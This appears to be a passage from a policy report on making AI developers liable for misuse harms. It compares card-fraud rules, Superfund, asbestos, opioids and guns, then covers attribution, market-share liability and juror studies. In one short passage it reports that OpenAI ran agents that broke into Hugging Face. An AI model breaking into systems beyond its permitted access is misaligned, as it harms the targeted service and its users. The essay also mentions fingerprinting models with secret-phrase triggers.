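American card payments offer a cleaner test because liability for fraud changed on a specific date. When a thief copied the magnetic strip of a card and used the fake in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. In October 2015 Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks shifted the loss to whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chip technology, so a bank that had issued a chip card no longer paid when a shop read only the strip.

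This resembles the rule under which each firm does its own task or pays the whole loss, and it worked quickly. By Visa's count, the number of shops accepting its chip cards grew from about 400,000 to more than 3 million in just over three years. At shops that had upgraded, losses to counterfeit cards fell by about three quarters in roughly two years. The networks gave petrol stations until 2021 because new pumps were expensive, and copied cards remained easy to use there in the meantime.

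A card's chip does not stop a thief from typing a stolen card number into a website. The Federal Reserve estimated in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose by more, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so displacement from in-person fraud accounts for only part of the increase.

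Britain had made a similar change in 2005. Twenty years later, Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) put losses on purchases made without the physical card at £423.5 million, 71% of the total. Changing who paid for fraud largely solved the problem of fake cards in shops but left the banks with fraud on remote purchases.

### Singapore's falling losses

Singapore's results look better than Britain's. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reported that scam cases fell 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to 16,821, and losses fell 17.9%, to about S$410.6 million. These declines are weak evidence that the December 2024 scheme for sharing phishing losses worked, because victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the reported cases, and the scheme does not cover those.

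Phishing, the type of scam closest to what the scheme covers, did become much less costly. So did several types that it does not cover:

| Scam type | Losses, first half of 2025 | Losses, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | S$30.0m | S$9.6m | −68% |
| Calls from a fake friend | S$3.0m | S$0.8m | −73% |
| Fake jobs | S$64.0m | S$34.9m | −45% |
| Impersonation of officials | S$132.9m | S$90.8m | −32% |
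| Fake investments | S$178.9m | S$169.8m | −5% |
| Faked business emails | S$19.5m | S$57.3m | +193% |

Calls from a fake friend are most similar to the father's fraud. Losses from these calls fell even more than losses from phishing, although no firm owes the victims anything under the scheme.

The government was taking many other measures at the time. It had ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonators. It introduced caning for scam offences at the end of 2025 and limited each person to ten mobile contracts in February 2026. In six months the police cut off 47,500 mobile lines and investigated more than 2,900 suspects. The police comparison doesn't isolate the scheme's effect either, because the scheme was already running in both periods. Earlier figures are no clearer, since cases fell 26% between the first halves of 2024 and 2025 but losses fell only 4%.

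Singapore's experience supports acting on many fronts more than it supports any one way of dividing the costs. It also suggests that a government can get platforms to act without making them refund victims. Cases in which the scammer first made contact through Facebook fell by 36%, though again no one knows how much of that fall the orders caused.

### From payments to hacking

The experience of the British receiving firms is the best guide to what might happen with AI-assisted hacking. They had little reason to look for rented accounts while other people bore the losses, and the worst of them improved sharply once they owed half of every refund. Software suppliers are in a similar position today because they have mostly avoided paying for break-ins that exploit flaws in their products. If suppliers owed part of a hospital's loss from a break-in, those with the most exploited products would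 gain the most from fixing them.

A hospital cannot inspect a supplier's records, just as British cash-machine users could not inspect their banks' computers, so a duty to pay would achieve little if the hospital had to prove the supplier careless. Such a duty would probably also lead attackers to shift to free software and foreign products that no rule covers.

The finding on moral hazard is less useful here because most bank customers didn't know about their refund, whereas a company knows what its insurance or a compensation scheme would cover and can cut its security budget accordingly. Organisations already bear most of their own losses from break-ins, and many still neglected basic security. Making hacked companies pay more may therefore do less for prevention than charging receiving banks did, because those banks had been paying nothing.

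The loss from a fraudulent transfer is also much easier to refund than the loss from a break-in. A transfer has an exact amount, one sending firm and one receiving firm, and the same regulator oversees both firms. A break-in may involve a flaw from one supplier, a password stolen from another and a server rented abroad, and the loss may consist mainly of weeks of lost business. The British evaluators could leave aside arguments about who should pay because the rule had already made each firm responsible for half.

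The chip shift had a similar advantage, because a shop knew what to buy and could buy it once. But a company that repairs every known flaw today may need to repair more next week, now that models can find new flaws and turn published repairs into attacks.

Payment firms also learn quickly whether their checks work. They closed about 58,400 refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026, so a firm that improves its checks can see the effect on its costs within months. A software supplier may go for years without a serious break-in through its product, and then face claims worth more than everything it owns.

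## Can producers be made to pay afterwards? Evidence from contaminated land, asbestos, opioids and guns

A software supplier facing claims worth more than its assets would be in the same position as several American asbestos makers in the 1980s. Asbestos was lawful, had spread into buildings and lungs where nobody could recover it, and went on killing people for decades. Much the same is true of buried chemical waste, prescription opioids and guns. Governments and victims have tried to make the companies behind all four pay afterwards, and have collected anything from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars.

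### What a late bill can still change

Retroactive charges cannot change what a company has already done, so the economic argument for them rests mostly on deterring others.

Governments often shield people from losses that a change in the law would cause, for instance by exempting whatever already exists. In the 1980s, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that this usually does harm, because people who count on protection have little reason to anticipate legal changes. A factory owner who suspects that a chemical is dangerous, and expects to pay if he is right, will use less of it before any law requires him to.

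The prospect of paying later deters a developer only if it is fairly likely. In the worked example, releasing the voice-cloning software earns the developer $20 million a year and costs other people $43 million. If the developer expected a 40% chance of having to pay the full $43 million, its expected cost would be $17.2 million and it would still release the software. The chance would have to be above about 47% to stop it.

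Delay weakens the warning further. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs only $19.9 million today to pay $43 million in ten years, so even a certain bill would no longer stop the release. If the bill came after twenty years, $9.2 million would be enough. Courts can add interest to the bill, which restores the incentive as long as the company still exists to pay.

If nobody could have foreseen the danger, charging producers afterwards is only a way to raise money. It may also lead some companies to avoid studying their products' risks, so that no document shows what they knew, and others to move their money where it can't be collected.

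The main alternative is for taxpayers to pay for past damage. James Boyd and Howard Kunreuther studied this choice in the 1990s for leaking underground fuel tanks. Suppose a petrol station owner has $120,000 in savings. Cleaning up an old leak would cost $150,000, and a new $50,000 tank would prevent another leak just as bad. If the law bills him for the old leak, he goes bankrupt and the rusty tank stays in the ground. If taxpayers pay for it, he can afford the new tank, but every other owner learns that taxpayers pay for leaks and has less reason to prevent them. A government could reduce this problem by paying only for owners who replace their tanks first.

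### Contaminated land

In the late 1970s Americans learned that some people were living on top of chemical waste, most famously at Love Canal in New York State. Congress responded in December 1980 with the law known as Superfund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), the law makes present and past owners and operators of a contaminated site liable for the clean-up. At a waste dump, the companies whose waste went there and the hauliers who chose the site are also liable.

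Liability under the US Superfund law is strict, so a company must pay even if it obeyed every rule of the time. It is retroactive, so it covers waste that companies dumped before 1980. It is also joint and several, so the government can collect the whole cost from any one liable party unless that party shows that its share of the damage is separate.

In a hypothetical case, a dump costs $30 million to clean up. One company, since dissolved, sent half of the waste, a second sent 30% and a third sent 20%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can demand all $30 million from the third company, which can then sue the second for its fair share. If a court splits the dissolved company's half in proportion to what the others sent, the second pays $18 million and the third pays $12 million, twice the cost of its own waste. If each company owed only for its own waste, the two would pay $9 million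 and $6 million, and the public would pay the other $15 million.

The EPA can order a liable company to do the cleanup itself. A company that refuses risks fines of up to $25,000 a day and damages of up to three times what the government spends doing the work instead.

Congress created a trust fund for sites where nobody liable can pay, financed by three taxes: 9.7 cents on a barrel of oil, $0.22 to $4.87 on a ton of various chemicals, and 0.12% on larger companies' income above $2 million. The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and Congress argued about them for a quarter of a century. Supporters saw them as the public's insurance against bankrupt polluters. Opponents said that many of the firms paying had never polluted anything and that the real polluters were already paying for most sites. Meanwhile, general taxes came to cover most of the government's share of cleanup costs. Laws passed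 in 2021 and 2022 restored the chemical tax at twice the old rates from July 2022, and the oil tax at 16.4 cents a barrel from January 2023, but not the income tax. Proposals for a levy on AI companies should allow for the possibility that it will lapse while the harm continues.

The law has raised a lot of money, but in its early years much of it was spent on disputes over who owed what. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon 1994), a study for the research institute RAND, estimated that private companies had spent about $11.3 billion at Superfund sites by 1991, and that about 36% of this, or $4 billion, went on such disputes. The share was 32% for the liable companies and 88% for their insurers, which fought the companies' attempts to recover their costs through old insurance policies. Dixon expected the overall share to fall to between 23% and 31% of private spending by the time the clean-ups were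 complete. An earlier RAND study, *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues 1992), found that the share varied considerably from site to site.

*How to Rescue Superfund*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, blames the legal battles on the liability rules themselves. This is partly right, because a company that could owe the whole bill has a strong reason to look for others to share it. But the rules also let the EPA get a site cleaned by pursuing one or two solvent companies, leaving companies to argue over fair shares at their own expense. If each company owed only its own share, the EPA would have to prove every share, and it would collect nothing from companies that no longer exist or can't pay.

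Such broad liability also affected people whose work was useful. Developers avoided old industrial land because buying it could make them liable. Some worried that firms would stop sending scrap for recycling because that could make them liable too. Congress exempted many lenders in 1996 and recyclers in 1999. In 2002 it exempted the smallest contributors, and buyers who had investigated a property's history before buying. The exemption for buyers changed their behaviour by giving them a reason to look for contamination. It is harder to tell how much waste companies kept out of the ground for fear of a future bill, because federal rules on waste disposal tightened in the same years.

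### Asbestos and the trusts

Congress passed no law like Superfund for asbestos. American factories, shipyards and building sites used the mineral widely until the early 1970s because it is durable and does not burn. Its fibres can cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, often decades after a worker breathes them in. Sick workers sued the manufacturers for selling a dangerous product without warning them, and in 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that manufacturers could be strictly liable for failing to warn.

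Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) found in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, and that at least 8,400 companies and insurers had paid out $70 billion. Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, or about $29 billion. The companies' own defence took 31 cents, and the claimants' lawyers and related costs took 27. The suits were about illness, so they did not remove asbestos from buildings.

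Workers without cancer filed about 90% of the new claims, and some evidence suggests that most of them could still carry out their daily activities normally. Their lawyers had a reason to file early, because the money might be gone by the time symptoms appeared. Carroll and colleagues report that at least 73 companies facing large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. The economist Michelle White put the number of asbestos bankruptcies at 85.

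In an ordinary bankruptcy, a company divides what it has among the people it owes. That does not work for asbestos, because many of the people it will owe are not ill yet. American courts and Congress therefore developed an arrangement in which the company puts cash, shares and insurance rights into a trust, and a court sends every present and future asbestos claim there. The company can then stay in business free of those claims. The trust sets a value for each illness and pays a percentage of it, which the trustees keep low enough to leave money for people who fall ill later. If a trust values a mesothelioma claim at $350,000 and pays 5%, the patient receives $17,500.

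Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust set up to pay its asbestos claims began work in 1988 and for most of the time since has paid 10% or less of the value of a claim. By 2011 there were about 60 asbestos trusts, which had paid roughly $17.5 billion. A trust is quicker and cheaper than a trial because claimants send in medical and work records and nobody has to prove fault again. But because the trusts pay such low percentages, workers still bear much of the loss.

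As the main asbestos producers went bankrupt, lawyers began suing companies less directly involved with the mineral. By 2002, 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification had at least one defendant, and some defendants were firms whose workers had only been near asbestos. Carroll and colleagues think this undermines deterrence, because managers who believe that lawsuits have little to do with their own conduct have no reason to change it. A developer that expected to pay for voice fraud whether or not it had published any software would likewise have no reason to change its conduct.

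### Opioids and the idea of abatement

As opioid addiction spread, states, cities, counties and Native American tribes were paying for ambulances, treatment and police. They sued the companies that had sold the painkillers to recover these costs, and many of the suits claimed public nuisance.

Public nuisance began in twelfth-century England as a way for the king to act against people who blocked roads or waterways. It later covered polluted water, stored explosives and diseased animals. The usual remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance at the expense of whoever controls it. In the opioid suits, governments asked for money to fund treatment and prevention. This avoided much of the difficulty of an ordinary product claim, because governments did not have to prove how each person became addicted and could seek money to limit future harm as well as to repay past spending. About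 3,000 suits relied mainly on public nuisance, according to *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (Miller, 2021).

Oklahoma was the first to test the idea, suing three groups of opioid manufacturers in 2017. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, while Johnson & Johnson went to trial. The judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for one year of a state plan with 21 programmes, with about half of the money going to addiction treatment. The state appealed, seeking 20 years of funding, or about $9.3 billion.

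In November 2021 the state's highest court threw out the whole award by five votes to one. The Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) gives three reasons why public nuisance does not suit products:

- A public right concerns something that everyone shares, such as air or water, and a large number of injured individuals does not create one.
- A manufacturer does not control its product after selling it, so it can't stop the harm. Johnson & Johnson had sold only 3% of the state's prescription opioids and had stopped promoting its strongest ones by 2015.
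- The claim has no time limit, so a company could owe money for ever for something it sold decades ago.

The court also said the plan was not abatement, because addiction would continue even if Johnson & Johnson paid for every programme. In its view, the award simply gave the state money for public services. The dissenting judge, James Edmondson, thought the majority had read the law too narrowly, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021).

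Other companies kept settling, because winning in Oklahoma did not protect them in other states. Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors had already agreed to a national deal with local governments that July. HealthDay's *Agencies in New York and Beyond Pass the Buck on Opioid Cash* (2026) puts the settlements' total at roughly $58 billion. Pharmacies such as CVS, Walgreens and Walmart are also paying, although they only filled the prescriptions. The governments accused distributors and pharmacies of ignoring signs that pills were going to illegal buyers.

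Purdue took longest to settle. State attorneys general began investigating it together in 2016, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its first settlement would have protected the Sackler family, who owned it, from future suits, but the US Supreme Court rejected that protection in 2024. The replacement settlement, worth $7.4 billion, took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026). The family paid $1.5 billion that day and Purdue paid about $900 million, and the rest will follow over the next 15 years. Between 2008 and 2016, the Sacklers had taken about $11 billion out of the company, partly because they feared lawsuits would reach them.

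Individual victims get a small part of this. Lawyers expect those who can prove they had a prescription for a Purdue opioid to receive between $8,000 and $16,000 before legal fees, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Judge approves Purdue opioid settlement*.

The lawyers' share of the opioid settlements is smaller than it was for asbestos, but hard to total. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that firms whose work had helped all the claimants would share $2.13 billion, under 5% of national settlements worth more than $46 billion. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2024) describes a second fund for lawyers with contracts to represent particular governments, and no total includes what the companies spent on their own defence. A court order published by the Maine Attorney General caps the fees that lawyers can enforce under those contracts at 15%. In the asbestos cases, lawyers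 and related costs took about 39% of what the claimants' side received. Governments that negotiate together under one judge can evidently pay their lawyers a much smaller share than sick workers who sue separately.

Most of the settlement money must be spent on reducing the harm from opioids, but the agreements list more than 100 suggested ways to do that. KFF Health News' *How Governments Spent Opioid Settlement Money* describes a database of more than 10,500 uses. State and local governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024, including about $615 million on treatment, $279 million on drugs that reverse overdoses and $227 million on housing. Some places bought night-vision equipment or gun silencers, and others paid firefighters' salaries. About 20% of the money cannot be traced through public records. HealthDay reports that local governments control 46% of New York's money,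 and that three state agencies have each said another agency should oversee it.

The total is also small compared with the harm. More than 800,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023, so $58 billion comes to about $72,000 for each death. Many of them had taken heroin or illegally made fentanyl, which these companies did not sell, though some had first become addicted to prescribed pills. A company weighing up a risky product today would expect a bill that arrives 20 or 30 years late, covers a fraction of the damage and may fall on different shareholders.

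### Guns and the immunity law

Gun makers have paid far less, though their products also do harm long after the sale. In the late 1990s, cities began suing them over the cost of gun crime, but most of the suits failed. Chicago and Cook County argued that manufacturers had knowingly supplied more handguns than lawful buyers wanted. In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that if the public had a right to be free from the criminal misuse of lawful products, brewers would be liable for drunk drivers. The Oklahoma judges later relied on this ruling.

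The industry still feared that some court would decide otherwise, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. As set out in the U.S. Code, it bars civil suits against manufacturers and sellers over the criminal or unlawful misuse of their guns, whether the claimant wants damages, fines or abatement. Everytown Law's *PLCAA Manual* (2026), from a gun-control group, lists six exceptions. A victim can still sue:

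- someone convicted of transferring a gun knowing that it would be used in a violent or drug crime;
- a seller who handed a gun to an obviously dangerous buyer, or who broke a safety law;
- a manufacturer or seller who knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if that caused the harm;
- a company that broke a contract or warranty;
- a manufacturer whose gun was defective and hurt someone during its intended use, unless a crime was the sole cause.

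The sixth exception lets the US attorney general enforce the gun laws. The third has mattered most. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 argued that Remington's advertising of its rifle had broken Connecticut's law on unfair marketing. Connecticut's highest court let the claim proceed, and in 2022 the insurers of Remington, which was bankrupt by then, agreed to pay $73 million.

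Mexico tried a broader version in 2021, when it sued seven American gun manufacturers. It has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 permits a year, yet its government estimates that up to 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes come from the United States. Mexico sought $10 billion, according to *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Mexico’s Attempt to Blame American Gun Manufacturers* (2025), published by ACRU, which had supported the gun makers in court. Mexico's basic complaint was negligence, which the immunity law blocks, so it argued that the manufacturers had knowingly broken the law by aiding and abetting dealers who sold illegally to traffickers.

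A trial judge dismissed Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers in 2022, and an appeal court revived it in 2024. The U.S. Supreme Court ended it without dissent in June 2025. *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) holds that aiding a crime means acting to help it succeed and wanting it to succeed. An ordinary merchant isn't liable merely for knowing that some customers will misuse what she sells. Mexico had not named the rogue dealers, the manufacturers sold to wholesalers rather than dealers, and the Court considered their failure to supervise the supply chain indifference at most.

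The court discussed two earlier cases that show when a company is responsible for assisting wrongdoers. In the first, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought 400 weaker ones a year. It also offered him discounts and carried on after the authorities warned it, so it was guilty of assisting him. In the second, social media companies knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS used their services and did too little to remove them. The companies were not liable, because they had offered the same service to everyone and then "stood back and watched".

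Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added in a separate opinion that Mexico was attacking practices that legislatures and voters had declined to prohibit (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). The ruling leaves room for other suits because the justices did not decide which laws count as laws on selling or marketing guns, the question that had decided the Sandy Hook case (Federalist Society, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). If enacted, the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), which was a discussion draft in June, would reduce that room by changing the definitions and making courts dismiss pending suits immediately.

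### How far the four cases apply to AI

| Harm | Who paid, and by what route | Money raised | Legal costs | What the rest bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated land | Owners, waste producers and hauliers under a retroactive statute, plus taxes on industry | $11.3 billion of private spending by 1991 | 36% | Clean-up |
| Asbestos | Manufacturers, then thousands of other firms, through lawsuits and bankruptcy trusts | $70 billion by 2002 | 58% | Compensation, and almost no prevention |
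| Opioids | Drugmakers, distributors and pharmacies, through settlements of nuisance suits | About $58 billion, over nearly two decades | At least $2.1 billion for the claimants' lawyers; defence costs unknown | Treatment, prevention and some unrelated spending |
| Guns | Hardly anyone, because of the 2005 immunity law | $73 million in the best-known settlement | Unknown | Compensation |

As with buried waste, many companies have contributed to the harm from published model weights, and some will have disappeared by the time anyone adds up the damage. Joint and several liability would let a government collect from those that remain. But a contaminated site stays in one place, so the EPA can test the soil, identify the chemicals and stop once the ground is clean. Voice fraud moves around and leaves little sign of which program the thief used, and a country has to pay to stop it every year.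 A retroactive charge for AI would therefore have to be a continuing payment, more like the tax on oil than the bill for cleaning up one dump.

Asbestos brought some companies more claims than they could pay, and automated attacks could do the same. But harm from AI misuse can come to light much sooner. An asbestos worker could wait 30 years for his diagnosis, while the father in the voice fraud knew about his loss the same afternoon. Bills for AI misuse could therefore arrive within a year or two, while the company that released the software still exists and its managers still work there. At 8% interest, a $43 million bill due in two years has a present cost of about $37 million, well above the $20 million the developer would earn from the release.

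The opioid settlements are the best precedent for making a whole chain of companies pay, since distributors and pharmacies contributed as well as drugmakers. But the supply chain for painkillers was short, and its companies kept records, so regulators could count the pills that reached each town. Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model. A developer that has published one also controls it even less than Johnson & Johnson controlled its patches and tablets, so the Oklahoma court's reasoning would protect that developer almost completely.

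It would help OpenAI much less in California's nuisance suit, because OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face and could have stopped them. California's courts have also been more willing than Oklahoma's to apply public nuisance law to products. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and they later settled for $305 million.

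Guns are the closest match for AI misuse, because a gun or a cloned voice does harm through misuse only when somebody decides to commit a crime. Chemical waste and asbestos make people ill without a criminal third party. Courts are reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for someone else's crime. The Chicago suit failed a year before the immunity law existed, so the law only reinforced a doubt that judges already had.

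The comparison with the social media companies suggests that a developer offering one general model to everyone would not be aiding fraud merely by knowing that some customers commit it. A developer that gave a call centre bulk discounts after police warned the developer about fraud there would look more like the mail-order pharmacy. Unlike a gun manufacturer that sells through wholesalers, a developer that runs its own service could also cut off such a customer.

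AI developers currently have no immunity like the gun makers', so a victim can still sue for ordinary negligence. Negligence is hard to prove, but the victim need not show that the developer wanted the crime to succeed. According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, the leading laboratories have been asking for protection. If Congress gave them protection modelled on the gun law, the father would have to prove that the program's maker had knowingly broken a law on selling voice-cloning software, and few such laws exist.

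## Can harm be traced to a developer, and can the developer pay?

Even without such a law, the father would need to know which program copied his daughter's voice before he could sue its maker. He has only a false caller number and a record of his payment to the student's account. Even if he found the maker, it might be a few volunteers with no money. Charging developers for harm works only if the harm can be traced to a developer who can pay.

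### What a crime reveals about the model

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can log every request. Anthropic could report that attackers had used Claude for espionage in 2025 because it had these records. A log shows what a customer asked for, but not always what the customer did with the answer. It also belongs to the company that a victim would sue, so the victim may need a court order to see it.

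An attacker who downloads a model leaves the developer no log of how he used it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attacker used a particular open-weight model. A developer that cares only about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish its weights, even though that is the riskier way to release a model. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this incentive, because a court may find a developer careless for choosing the riskier release without good reason. But the developer pays only if a victim can link his loss to its model, so negligence law does less to correct the incentive when the model is hard to trace.

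Public lists of incidents are of limited help in tracing harm to a developer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two databases, AIID and AIAAIC, that together with academic studies document hundreds of AI-related incidents, including voice-cloning scams. Such lists are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, but they seldom identify the program behind a particular scam call, because the victim and the police don't know it.

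Investigators can sometimes identify a model from a copy of it or from its output. A developer can train its model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, to favour certain words slightly, or to carry a hidden pattern in its weights. Researchers can also compare an unknown model with known ones to work out its ancestry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can get around these methods, but that the methods are informative in many cases. It says that how well the marks survive fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour, is an open question. Most of these methods require a copy of the model or a sample of its output. In the father's case, the police would need the thief's computer or a recording of the call.

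### Altered models and foreign makers

Suppose the police seize the computer and find an altered version of a well-known model. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies the training data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth offers it to the public and a user does harm with it. Proving how much each contributed takes expertise and, ideally, access to the companies' private systems. The paper suggests following Superfund, the American law on contaminated land, by making each contributor prove that its share is smaller than claimed. This would put the burden of proof on the companies, which have the records.

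The paper would reduce a developer's liability when someone downstream strips the safeguards from a model that customers use through the developer's servers. The argument is weaker for a developer that published its weights, because it could foresee that people would strip the safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's malicious instruction can break the chain of causation, but that a developer that carelessly built an easily exploited tool may still share the liability.

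Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away does not shield developers from liability, because that defence relies on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Ordinary tort law does not excuse harm because the person who caused it acted generously. Even if developers lose that defence, the victim still has to prove that the free model caused his loss.

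If the model came from abroad, its developer may have no office, bank account or customers in the victim's country, and courts in the developer's home country may refuse to enforce a judgment against it.

### Suing without knowing whose program it was

Judges have often made causation easier to prove when the usual rules would leave a whole class of victims with nothing. Ramakrishnan's examples include *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug. Judge Guido Calabresi, who had developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, ruled that a jury may infer that a careless act caused an accident if the act was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely. This would help a victim who knows which developer to sue but cannot show that better testing would have prevented his loss, though it would not help the father find out whose program the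 thief used.

Under joint and several liability, the rule used in Superfund cases, any one liable party can owe the whole bill, which helps when some of the others have vanished. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a rich defendant who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury may have to pay $99,000, because only the victim's own 1% share is deducted.

Legislators disagree about which rule suits AI. The European Union's new product liability rules impose joint and several liability on the companies responsible. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would allow the same along the whole chain from developer to user. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Under either rule, the victim must first show that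 at least one defendant is liable.

Market-share liability was an answer to the problem of harm that cannot be traced to one maker. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. Page (2019), in *Write This Down*, explains that hundreds of companies made the drug, that every dose was chemically identical, and that the daughters generally could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each maker owed its market share of her damages unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. She still had to prove the rest of her case, including that the drug was dangerous.

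For example, suppose four makers produce all the voice-cloning software in use, and thieves use it to steal $8,000 from each of 10,000 people, or $80 million in all. The shares are invented, and the bills are in millions of dollars.

| Maker | Share of users | Share of frauds | Bill if courts could trace every fraud | Bill by share of users | Bill by share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells a service with strict checks | 40% | 5% | 4 | 32 | 72 |
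| B sells a service with few checks | 20% | 25% | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| C gives its weights away | 30% | 50% | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| D is abroad and out of reach | 10% | 20% | 16 (not collected) | 8 (not collected) | 0 |

Under a rule like the one in *Sindell*, the father would receive $3,200 from A, $1,600 from B and $2,400 from C. He would bear the remaining $800, because the California court later held that each maker owes only its own share.

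Each maker's bill depends on how many users it has, not how many of them are thieves. Makers would therefore pay roughly for the harm their own programs did if every program were equally useful to thieves. A similar assumption was fair for identical pills, but A's checks keep thieves out. As a result, A pays eight times the harm it causes, while C pays little more than half of its own. A also gains little from stricter checks, since letting in fewer thieves does little to reduce its bill.

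A court could instead estimate each maker's share of the frauds from a sample. If the police had recordings of a few hundred calls and could identify the programs behind most of them, A's bill would fall to about $4 million and its checks would be worth their cost. The estimate depends on identification methods that still work after people alter the software.

A charge based on revenue needs no tracing, but it would take $72 million from A and nothing from C. Similarly, a charge based on the computing power used in training would fall mostly on the makers of large general models, because cloning a voice takes a much smaller model. Both charges can raise money, as a levy does, but neither gives C a reason to act differently.

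### How jurors move the blame

When a victim does find the right company, a jury may have to decide how much of the fault is the company's. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign fault in an online study of 199 Americans, each of whom judged two of four invented cases. In one, which resembled the father's case, scammers faked a kidnapping with a voice cloned from Mrs V's TikTok videos, and Mr V failed to check the story.

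Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person who used it and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the system at least once.

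In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. They then moved the system's 15% in different ways. The dollar figures below apply their answers to a $10,000 loss, assuming the user has no money and the victim can collect only from the company.

| Where the system's 15% went | Victim | Company | User | Victim collects if the company owes only its share | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
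|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $5,500 | $9,000 |
| To all three in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $4,700 | $8,800 |
| To the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $3,000 | $7,500 |

If a company should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee, all of the system's blame should go to the company. In 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that blamed the system, some of that blame went to the victim or the user instead. Much of this was rescaling, as in the table's middle row. After allowing for rescaling, the researchers found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The blame that moved had been on the system, so the study doesn't show that jurors generally excuse AI companies.

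The judgments of the fake kidnapping case are more worrying for the father. In one group, 44 of 52 assigned the company no fault, and joint and several liability cannot make a company pay if the jury assigns it 0% of the fault. However, the researchers wrote the case so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, and people might assign more fault to a company that knowingly skipped its checks.

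In the last round, the researchers told participants how their percentages would translate into money. Two-thirds learned of a rule under which a small change in fault can greatly change who pays. Only 10 of their 258 judgments then crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would rarely invent fault to make a rich company pay, and they recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. The evidence is modest, since the participants decided alone and with no real money at stake. One participant raised a company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold in his group, and justified it with an assumption that was not in the case.

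*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding. Its participants saw the developer as a strong cause of the harm, so they attributed less of it to the user. The two studies are compatible, because a person can think a developer helped cause a harm without thinking the developer was at fault.

### When damages exceed assets

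A developer is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and who can choose among three sets of safety measures. The costs and chances of catastrophe in the table are his. The last two columns, in millions of dollars, are calculated from them and assume that the developer must always pay for the harm.

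| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total | Everyone's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

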